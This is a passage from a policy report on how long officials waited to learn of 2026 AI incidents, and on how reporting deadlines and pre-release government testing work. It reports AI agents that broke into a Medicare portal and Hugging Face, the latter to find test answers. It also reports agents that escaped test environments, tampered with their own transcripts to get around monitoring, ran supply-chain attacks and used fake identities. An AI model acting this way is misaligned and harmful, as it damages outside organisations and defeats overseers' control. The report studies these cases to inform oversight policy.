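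Lawsuits create a similar problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. GovAI proposes testing legal protection for companies that report early and openly. Under Moran's bill, courts couldn't use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and governments couldn't use its contents to regulate or punish that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. People could still sue over the incident using evidence they obtained elsewhere, and agencies could use the report to respond to a danger.

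That protection would probably produce franker reports, but it could leave officials unsure what they can use the reports for. If a report revealed that a developer's safeguards were weak, an agency could use it to deal with the immediate threat. The agency could also use it to require stricter safeguards if a court saw this as preventing a risk, which the bill allows, but not if the court saw it as regulation, which the bill forbids.

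## How long officials waited in the incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents got into outside computer systems without permission while their developers were training or testing them. Enough dates are public to measure how long officials waited in two of these cases and to put rough limits on the wait in three more. Blank cells in the table mean that no firm date is available.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to government | Public disclosure | First official action |
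| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 15 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | by 16 July from the victim; by 23 July about OpenAI's role | 16 July by the victim; 21 July by OpenAI | |
| Anthropic, three organisations | from April | | | 30 July | |
| Google, three companies | May | | | about 19 September | |
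| UK AI Security Institute, test runs | 25–28 July | | | 4–5 August | |

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and publishes Medicare statistics through an online portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs how an internal OpenAI agent breached that portal, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, the agent hacked into the portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time (still 18 June in the United States). It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

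Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the Medicare breach at first. According to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that the system had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way through. Those refusals might have served as a warning, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its systems missed the breach. OpenAI found it only after the July attack on Hugging Face led the company to search the records of billions of old training and test runs. It had documented the breach by 12 August.

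The breach therefore went undiscovered for up to 54 days. For the first 31 days, OpenAI had no strong reason to look back because it had not yet traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The search then took up to 23 more days. Without the July attack, the breach might still be unknown.

OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company says it waited so that it could give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, though the email it eventually sent was five paragraphs long. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia could have used them, because it needed to know only roughly where the portal's flaw was to take the portal offline.

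The notice came 83 days after the breach, counting both dates in the same time zone. Albanese's dates give 84 days because they combine an American date with an Australian one. Time horizons grow by about 91% in 83 days if they double every 89 days, and by about 60% if they double every four months.

The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox where the public can send tips about security flaws. The news then moved up through the government:

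| Who learned of the breach | Date | Days after the email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services Australia's cybersecurity team | 11 September | 1.5 |
| Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency | 15 September | 5.6 |
| The responsible minister and her advisers | 17 September | 7 |
| The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | 19 September | 9 |
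| The public | 24 September | 14 |

The handling delay depends on which official you count. Services Australia could switch off the portal itself and did so at 6 p.m. on 15 September, 5.6 days after the email arrived. The email went unread for about a quarter of that time. A weekend followed, and staff then had to confirm that the flaw was real. The agency already had a 24-hour cybersecurity centre, so routing such emails there could have saved most of the first day and a half.

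The news took nine days to reach the officials who could respond to OpenAI's conduct as well as to the flaw. Staff had rated the incident "low" impact, which was reasonable for a portal of aggregate statistics but overlooked that an AI agent had broken into a government system. A submission to the minister on 18 September stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. Less than a week later, Albanese announced that Australia had expressed its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. SBS News published the story, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), on the morning of 24 September, Australian time.

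Services Australia did not contact the AI Safety Institute until a member of the minister's staff asked about it on 19 September. OpenAI's email had described a "security vulnerability", so it went to people who fix vulnerabilities. They concentrated on closing the hole and checking the logs, as their job required, and nobody in that chain was responsible for asking what the incident showed about AI agents.

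### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems to look for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had also told law enforcement by then, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

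Officials had a report within five days of the first break-in, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. But they could learn from it only that an unidentified AI agent had attacked a company, so they couldn't ask the developer to stop the agent or explain what else it might do.

OpenAI's own security software raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. The discovery delay was nine days.

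OpenAI told Hugging Face of the connection that day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings, which it didn't do for the Medicare breach. Neither that statement nor the updates of 28 and 29 July mention a report to any government. On 23 July, a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (CNA, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). He could have received it at any time from 20 July, so it came at most about three days after OpenAI's discovery. Someone other than OpenAI could have briefed him.

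Other officials have given even less detail. Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", but he gave no date.

Bonta's investigation was public by 6 September. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he sued the company on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI traced the attack. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping the test environment. Fifteen states have also demanded more transparency. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released"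 the experimental model, but OpenAI says the model was for internal use only. Even officials pursuing the company seem to have had an imprecise account of what happened.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI could have learned of the problem earlier. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three occasions on which staff saw part of it:

- On 26 May or thereabouts, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
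- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a message board, and the on-call staff decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, responders found an administrator-level compromise of the server that hosted the message board. OpenAI took the server offline, made some repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board, although responders had found it more than a week earlier. Evidently, delays can also happen inside a company. If a law starts the reporting period when the developer "discovers" something, the company may be able to argue that an on-call engineer's knowledge doesn't count.

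None of these events had hurt anyone, so a reporting rule triggered by harm would not have covered any of them. If a law had instead required a report within 72 hours of finding that agents had broken through internal controls, and that period had started on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. Officials might have done nothing useful with it in three days, but they could at least have asked why the tests were running again.

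OpenAI also says that a monitoring system it has since introduced, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company made it knowing what to look for. Even a system half as effective would have meant a delay of less than nine days.

### Discovery took longer than reporting

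| Delay | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | up to 54 days | 9 days |
| Reporting | at least 29 days | at most about 3 days |
| Handling | 5.6 days until the agency acted, 9 days to reach the prime minister's office | unknown |

Discovery accounted for most of the delay in both cases, taking about two-thirds of the 83 days in the Medicare case and at least three-quarters of the time before Kratsios's briefing in the other.

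The attack on Hugging Face was probably easier to find because it was so large. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production machines, and its security team was already investigating. In the Medicare case, the agent read some files and settings, obtained a list of files and created one small test file. Small intrusions like this do less damage but may stay hidden longer.

Discovery can be much faster than this. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a 20 September incident in which, according to California's complaint, another OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before people stepped in. If monitoring catches most incidents that quickly, reporting and handling will make up nearly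 all of the delay, and legal deadlines will matter far more than they would have in June.

### Whether a legal deadline applied

No AI-specific deadline clearly applied to either case. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, though the government wants to introduce one in 2027. California's 15-day rule was in force, but state officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below its threshold. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers that gap a mistake.

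The attack may have come closest to meeting the law's entry on deception. Chan and colleagues note that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which could count as getting around the developer's monitoring. For the entry to apply, the developer would still have had to conclude that the tampering showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The EU Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches fits both events better. But the Code is voluntary, and European rules may exempt models used only internally. OpenAI would have had a weaker case for that exemption in the Hugging Face incident, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part in the attack.

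The next table shows when reports would have been due if a deadline had applied, counting from 12 August for Medicare and 20 July for Hugging Face.

| Time limit | Medicare report due | Days since the breach | Hugging Face report due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 57 | 23 July |
| 5 days | 17 August | 59 | 25 July |
| 15 days | 27 August | 69 | 4 August |
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 83 | White House briefing by 23 July |

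Australia would have waited 57 days even under a 72-hour limit. It might never have received the report, because existing rules send reports to American or European authorities. A Californian office could have received a report of the Medicare breach on time and had no duty to warn the Australian government, whose portal had the flaw.

OpenAI has since set its own disclosure deadlines. On 18 September, a member of the Australian minister's staff cited news reports that the company would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. OpenAI had taken about 20 business days to send the Medicare email. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company also wants California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach other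 organisations' security. Monitoring would have helped Australia more than the deadlines, since most of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

### Tests run by companies and by a government

Less is known about the other three cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of those tests to April, so the public heard about it 91 to 120 days later. bzh.life reports that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies in May. Google confirmed this around 19 September, 111 to 141 days later. These figures don't measure the reporting delay, because either company may have told a government much earlier. They also don't show how much of the wait came before the company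 knew.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident in its own test runs between 25 and 28 July. The incident became public on 4 or 5 August, after a delay of 7 to 11 days, far shorter than the Anthropic and Google delays. A short delay is to be expected when a government runs the test, because its own staff see the results and the reporting delay to that government almost disappears. Other governments, and anyone whose systems the model reached, still depend on the tester to tell them.

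But the case is weak evidence that government testing is faster. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack ten days after the first break-in, and no government was running that test. The British runs also began four days after OpenAI's announcement, which had given anyone testing an AI agent good reason to check which systems it had accessed. The Anthropic and Google incidents began before the announcement.

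### The export directive of 12 June

Officials acted much faster in June, though they were responding to new models rather than an incident. The US government issued an export-control directive on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched them. The Trump administration placed temporary restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI to stop America's adversaries from misusing their technology, according to natoaktual.cz, which drew on the Washington Post.

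If officials first learned what the models could do from the documents Anthropic published at launch, the handling delay was three days, which is very short. If they had test results beforehand, the delay was longer. They also knew by 7 April at the latest, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that the company's models could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software. The directive came 66 days after that announcement.

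The American officials probably began preparing before the launch, because three days is very little time to draft a directive, agree on it across departments and have lawyers check it. In Australia, news of the Medicare breach took nine days just to reach the prime minister's office. The Americans' task was also easier in some respects, because they knew which company and models were involved, had an existing legal power to use, and didn't have to search logs to confirm that something had happened.

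The directive is therefore good evidence that a government can act within days of a launch, but not that officials would handle an unexpected report as quickly. Measuring how quickly they responded would require knowing when Anthropic first gave officials test results for these models and when officials began drafting the directive.

### Incidents missing from the count

The measured delays are probably shorter than the true average, because they cover only incidents that someone found and made public, and the incidents that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing. According to California's complaint, by mid-November OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. If these numbers are right, about two-thirds of the known incidents were still not public. No court has tested the allegations, and the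 incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The missing cases include some that affected governments. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations by 25 September, including some public agencies, and generally withholds their names. Newspapers identified the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the Department of Education and the Department of Commerce, which would receive incident reports under both federal bills. The dates when these three agencies learned what had happened are not public.

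A large share of the sample also comes from OpenAI, which searched its old records after July. A developer that never searched its records would have fewer incidents to disclose and could appear safer or quicker to report than it is.

Incident dates are also an imperfect guide to when capabilities jumped, because a model may have had an ability for weeks before a break-in reveals it. In the Hugging Face case, agents first got around the internet restrictions on 26 May, 46 days before they broke into the company. Counting from 26 May would add those 46 days to the total delay.

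Some capability jumps, such as when a developer automates its own research, may never cause an incident. Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover this kind of internal use or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

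## Government testing tied to a model's release

If government staff can test a model themselves, they don't have to wait for the company to report its own results. American and British officials usually run these tests in the weeks before a release. The developer chooses a release date, counts back the number of days it will allow for testing, and gives the testers access on that day. The schedule doesn't depend on when the model first gained a dangerous ability.

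Suppose the company in the water-utility example plans to give its model to outside partners on day 150 and allows 30 days for government tests. The testers get access on day 120, which is 87 days after the company's own staff began using the model on day 33. In general:

*internal use before government access = time from first internal use to release − access period*

If the company then finds that its safeguards are too weak and postpones the release by 60 days, government access is delayed by 60 days too, and the wait grows from 87 days to 147. Officials may therefore wait longer for access to a model because its developer has become more worried about it, unless the developer gives them access before release.

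Finishing tests by the time a model is released is a reasonable way to prevent misuse by customers, who can't use the model until then. But someone could steal the weights before release, or the model could do harm while working for its developer. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal, so a test tied to a release might never have covered it.

### The order of 2 June 2026

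On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, consults other officials and then decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

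Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The access period therefore comes before the first limited release, which may be weeks before the public one. For Claude Mythos Preview, a full 30 days would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff started using the model.

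Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that allowed only three would still comply with the order. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model qualifies. If a developer waits two weeks for that decision and doesn't move the release, nearly half of a 30-day period is lost. The test for whether a model qualifies covers only hacking, so a model that had become very good at designing pathogens or running AI research wouldn't qualify on those grounds.

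One clear advantage of this arrangement over a filing to a state office is that the agencies involved can act on the results. The order directs CISA to help local utilities and rural hospitals get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. In the water-utility example, this could cut handling from 12 days to a few.

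The order gives the government no power to block a release, and it expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, suggest that such a developer might find it harder to win government contracts. The government can also restrict models under other laws, as it did ten days after the order when it applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Developers may therefore regard the framework as less voluntary than it looks.

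### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

A May draft of the order would have allowed government access for up to 90 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials pushed to cut that to 14 days. The White House pulled the draft on 21 May. Arnold & Porter write that Trump had reportedly worried it would hold American companies back in competing with Chinese models. He signed the 30-day version 12 days after the draft was pulled.

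The companies probably wanted a short period because waiting costs them sales and gives rivals time to catch up. Levi and colleagues warn that even 30 days may delay public releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra about 75 days later, so a 90-day wait could be longer than the time a model remains its developer's best. The likely argument for 90 days is that officials need time to test a model and then fix any systems it can break into.

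The table applies the three periods to the water-utility example. It assumes a release to partners on day 150, 14 days of government testing and the same 12 days of handling.

| Access period | Testers get access | Official has the result | Compared with the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | day 136 | day 162 | 12 days after |
| 30 days | day 120 | day 146 | 4 days before |
| 90 days | day 60 | day 86 | 64 days before |

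Only the 90-day period leaves the utilities much time for repairs. Even then, the official learns of the problem 34 days later than in the original example, where the company reported its own finding and the official received it on day 52.

A long access period doesn't have to delay the release, because the government can test while the company finishes its own work. In the example, the company knows about the ability by day 30 and could give officials access on day 60 without changing its plans for day 150. But the officials would be testing an unfinished model, so some of their results might not apply to the final version. More people would also have access to an unreleased model for longer, which increases the risk of a leak.

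### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that, according to a White House official, they finished on time. It adds that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed the framework to reporters on 3 August but didn't describe its contents.

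The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Homeland Security News Wire's commentary *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* cites an Axios report that the government would also keep secret which companies the framework covers, what criteria it uses and who the trusted partners are. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the text published. She also notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers, who will find it hard to plan around a threshold they have never seen.

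The government has good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to score just under the threshold. But the public could safely know how many days the NSA has to decide whether a model qualifies and how soon a bad result must reach someone senior. Without those numbers, outsiders can't estimate the handling delay.

### Standing agreements with testers

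The US and UK governments were already testing models before the order. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with developers. tokenfeed.pages.dev's *The government gets early access to AI* lists five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The companies also supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards for testing. Testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is also voluntary, though Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than the American framework.

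Testing under an agreement of this kind can continue after a launch. In July 2025, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and used it to learn how the system was built. CAISI later attacked the released version and found new vulnerabilities, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

A fixed launch date can also leave too little time to check a company's last changes. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how OpenAI addressed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before release. OpenAI said that in its own testing campaigns, the final configuration blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that it had verified. AISI could not test that configuration properly, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's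 claim.

### Documents due at release

Some rules require documents instead of a test when a model is released. Kwon and Casper explain that California's SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, and defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories produce a Model Report with detailed test results and descriptions of capabilities when they place a model on the market.

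A company can wait until release to complete either document. If the water-utility company did so, it would first describe the model publicly on day 150, after 117 days of internal use. For a model that stays inside the company, European regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework, which describes its procedures and not what any particular model can do.

The EU Code calls for updates to a model's Model Report when its capabilities change materially, and new tools or more computing power for each task can count as such a change. These updates help after a release, but a model that has never been on the market may have no Model Report to update.

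### The dates for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra shows how these channels worked in practice.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | OpenAI warns that Astra may reach its Critical level for hacking | −27 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for later versions | −6 |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | −2 |
| 3 September | Selected organisations get access, and OpenAI publishes its safety report | 0 |
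| 28 September | AISI publishes findings on unauthorised attacks | 25 |
| 1 December | AISI reports that Astra can take over a hardened test network | 89 |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra is the first model the company has classed as Critical. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release to add safety testing after it realised that Astra might reach this level.

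The dates when the British and US governments first had access to Astra are not public. AISI tested Astra before the public release, so British access began before 3 September. CBS News reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for US government review, but gives no access date. A personal blog, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), lists the US government among the first testers of the full version, which has fewer restrictions on hacking work. If the US government had a full 30 days before the rollout, its access began on 4 August, the day of the White House briefing on the framework.

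OpenAI was using Astra internally before the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes restricted use at first, then wider use as a coding agent, but doesn't date either stage. The company must have had a working version by 7 August, when it issued its warning. The warning gave every government at least 27 days' notice before the rollout that a dangerous model might be coming. No law discussed so far specifically required OpenAI to issue it.

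### What the British tests added

AISI's September findings were less reassuring than OpenAI's own. OpenAI had put its models in simulated tests where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises AISI's results from a different simulation. Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive the software's developers. It still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that the targets were off limits.

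Both sets of results can be right, because the tests were different. AISI had switched off the filters that block hacking, and Astra may have behaved differently when it noticed signs of a simulation. But an official who had read only OpenAI's safety report on 3 September would have had too favourable a view of the model. Six days later, OpenAI amended the report to acknowledge that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. AISI's results became public 25 days after the launch, though British officials may have known of them before it.

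The December results came from a harder test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

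These runs also took place without the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, 89 days after organisations began using Astra, a government body was publishing important new evidence about it. Testing before release can find only what the tests available at the time can detect, so testers need access to old models as well as new ones.

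GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks by then. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version and had expected the new test to last for months. The prime minister had the findings by 30 November. A day later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences and warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. That advice might have been more useful before the release, but the centre would have had to base it on unfinished results.

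### A model that never came out

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

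It isn't publicly known whether any government tested GPT-6.1 Astra. Under the June order, that could depend on when OpenAI planned to give the model to partners. If the planned date was 1 October, a full access period would have begun on 1 September, giving officials almost four weeks with the model before the news broke. If it was 31 October, access would have begun on 1 October, after OpenAI had cancelled the release.

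If a developer shelves a model, a testing deadline counted back from its release never arrives. California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report don't become due either. The developer can keep using the model internally, and it has to send California a summary of the risks only if it has assessed them. Officials without special access learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from the press.

Tying government testing to release has a serious flaw, because officials can lose sight of a model just when its developer decides it is too dangerous to sell. Testing a later release may not fill the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after the report and, judging by its version number, probably shares much with its predecessor. If OpenAI had fixed the behaviour that worried it, officials who tested only the newer model would have seen the abilities but not the problem.

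### How far existing rules reach internal use

Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws have this flaw because they follow the pattern of product safety law, which assumes that risk begins when a product reaches the market. They studied the EU rules, the California and New York laws and a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, as they stood in January 2026. They found that the rules are often unclear about which internal uses they cover, and that assessments at fixed points miss changes a company makes between them. Regulators also have no independent way to find out which internal models exist.

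The Senate bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. It would ban developers that don't comply from deploying a model, but the ban applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years before anyone enforced the law, unless an employee spoke up.

The argument is harder to make about the state laws, because New York's and California's rules on frameworks and quarterly summaries both address internal use. California also protects employees who work on critical safety risks and raise concerns. Kwon and Casper acknowledge these provisions. They object that the laws require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house but don't define the word, so a company could claim that a model its engineers use every day is still in development.

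The Astra case suggests that they are more right about information than about coverage. OpenAI's own safety framework required safeguards for Astra's internal deployment, and the company paused work that didn't meet them. SB 53 can make such promises enforceable, but a company can follow its framework without telling an official that a new model exists. If OpenAI assessed the risks of Astra's internal use in August and reported by calendar quarter, its summary may not have arrived until after 30 September, which was nearly four weeks after the rollout.

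Kwon and Casper are more optimistic about Europe. They read the AI Act as covering most internal models that do real work, because one of its recitals treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, which OpenAI might have invoked in the Hugging Face case. A regulator could reply that a model that writes the code for the next product is essential to that product. Even if the regulator won, the detailed Model Report would still depend on the model being placed on the market.

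They also describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to establish that a law applies, but can't demand that information until they have established that the law applies. This seems overstated for companies, because frontier developers are few and well known, and New York will require large ones to register. It is fair for individual models, since a register of developers doesn't list the models each one is running internally.

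Nuclear regulators avoid the problem by placing inspectors inside plants with live monitoring data, and Anthropic's plan to admit outside evaluators would be a step in that direction. The June order also lets a developer consult the government about a model still in development, possibly months before release. But only the developer can start that consultation, and the order sets no deadline for doing so.

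## The deadlines compared with three speeds of progress

A deadline that is short enough at one rate of progress can be far too long at another. The growth figures below were calculated for this report. Only the doubling times and the results credited to a source come from published work.

### Slow and current progress

For the slow case, take a time-horizon doubling time of 207 days, close to the seven months that METR originally reported. Doubling times of 120 and 89 days represent the more recent estimates. The growth factor during a delay of L days is still 2^(L/D), which gives:

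*15 days: 2^(15/207) = 1.05, 2^(15/120) = 1.09, 2^(15/89) = 1.12*

*91 days: 2^(91/207) = 1.36, 2^(91/120) = 1.69, 2^(91/89) = 2.03*

| Delay | Example | Growth if D = 207 days | If D = 120 days | If D = 89 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | New York's incident deadline from 2027 | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 15 days | California's incident deadline | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| 30 days | longest wait for a monthly filing | 11% | 19% | 26% |
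| 84 days | the Medicare breach, by the Australian prime minister's dates | 32% | 62% | 92% |
| 91 days | longest wait for a quarterly filing | 36% | 69% | 103% |

At any of these speeds, time horizons grow little before either incident deadline. A 12% increase would rarely change what a sensible official does, but a doubling could. The average wait for a quarterly filing is half the longest wait, but at the fastest rate time horizons still grow by about 43% in that time.

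Shortening the doubling time from 207 days to 89 has the same effect as making every delay 2.3 times longer. A legislature that was content with 36% growth between quarterly filings would now need a filing every 39 days to keep growth between filings at that level. If growth in time horizons at Anthropic has sped up as much as growth in the company's own index, the doubling time there is closer to 45 days. Time horizons would then grow 26% during a 15-day delay and about fourfold in a quarter. For messy research work, where Naam found much slower growth, the 207-day column may be the better guide.

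The table covers only the legal limits. The water-utility example adds 30 days of measurement and 12 of handling, which turns a 15-day reporting delay into 57 days. At the 89-day doubling time, growth over the delay rises from 12% to 56%. Cutting the limit to three days would reduce the total to 45 days and growth to 42%. If the company reported as soon as it accepted its test result, the official would still be 42 days behind, with 39% growth. The calculation also assumes that a law requires the company to report the capability, but neither state's incident deadline requires this.

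### Ten times today's pace

If everything about AI progress ran ten times faster, each day of delay would contain ten days of progress at today's pace.

| Delay | Equivalent at today's pace |
| --- | --- |
| 3 days | about a month |
| 15 days | five months |
| 30 days | ten months |
| 84 days | 2.3 years |
| 91 days | 2.5 years |

In five months of 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from 109 minutes, for Grok 4, to 289 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The nearest comparison for two and a half years is the gap between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts their time horizons at about four minutes and three hours. Both comparisons probably understate the change to expect over the same lengths of time now, because progress has sped up.

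At this speed, the 57-day total from the water-utility example would cover as much progress as 19 months at today's rate. Measurement and handling alone would account for 14 of those months, so even an instant report would describe a model far behind the developer's latest.

Tenfold progress is a much bigger change than tenfold productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how Anthropic's staff could feel about 12 times as productive while the company's progress only doubled. Progress also depends on computing power, and new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Under simple assumptions, she estimates that researchers would have to work roughly ten times faster to double the pace of progress. An official who hears a company claim a tenfold speed-up should therefore ask whether it means productivity or progress.

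### The explosion model, month by month

Progress would take time to reach ten times today's pace. In Chan and colleagues' model, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. The table shows the month in which a doubling becomes as short as each deadline, counting from when AI systems take over all AI research (month 0). Software quality is a different measure from time horizon, so these growth rates don't apply to the first table.

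| Doubling | Begins in month | Length | Pace compared with the first doubling | Comparable deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0 | 137 days | 1 | none |
| 3rd | 7.9 | 80 days | 1.7 times | 84 and 91 days |
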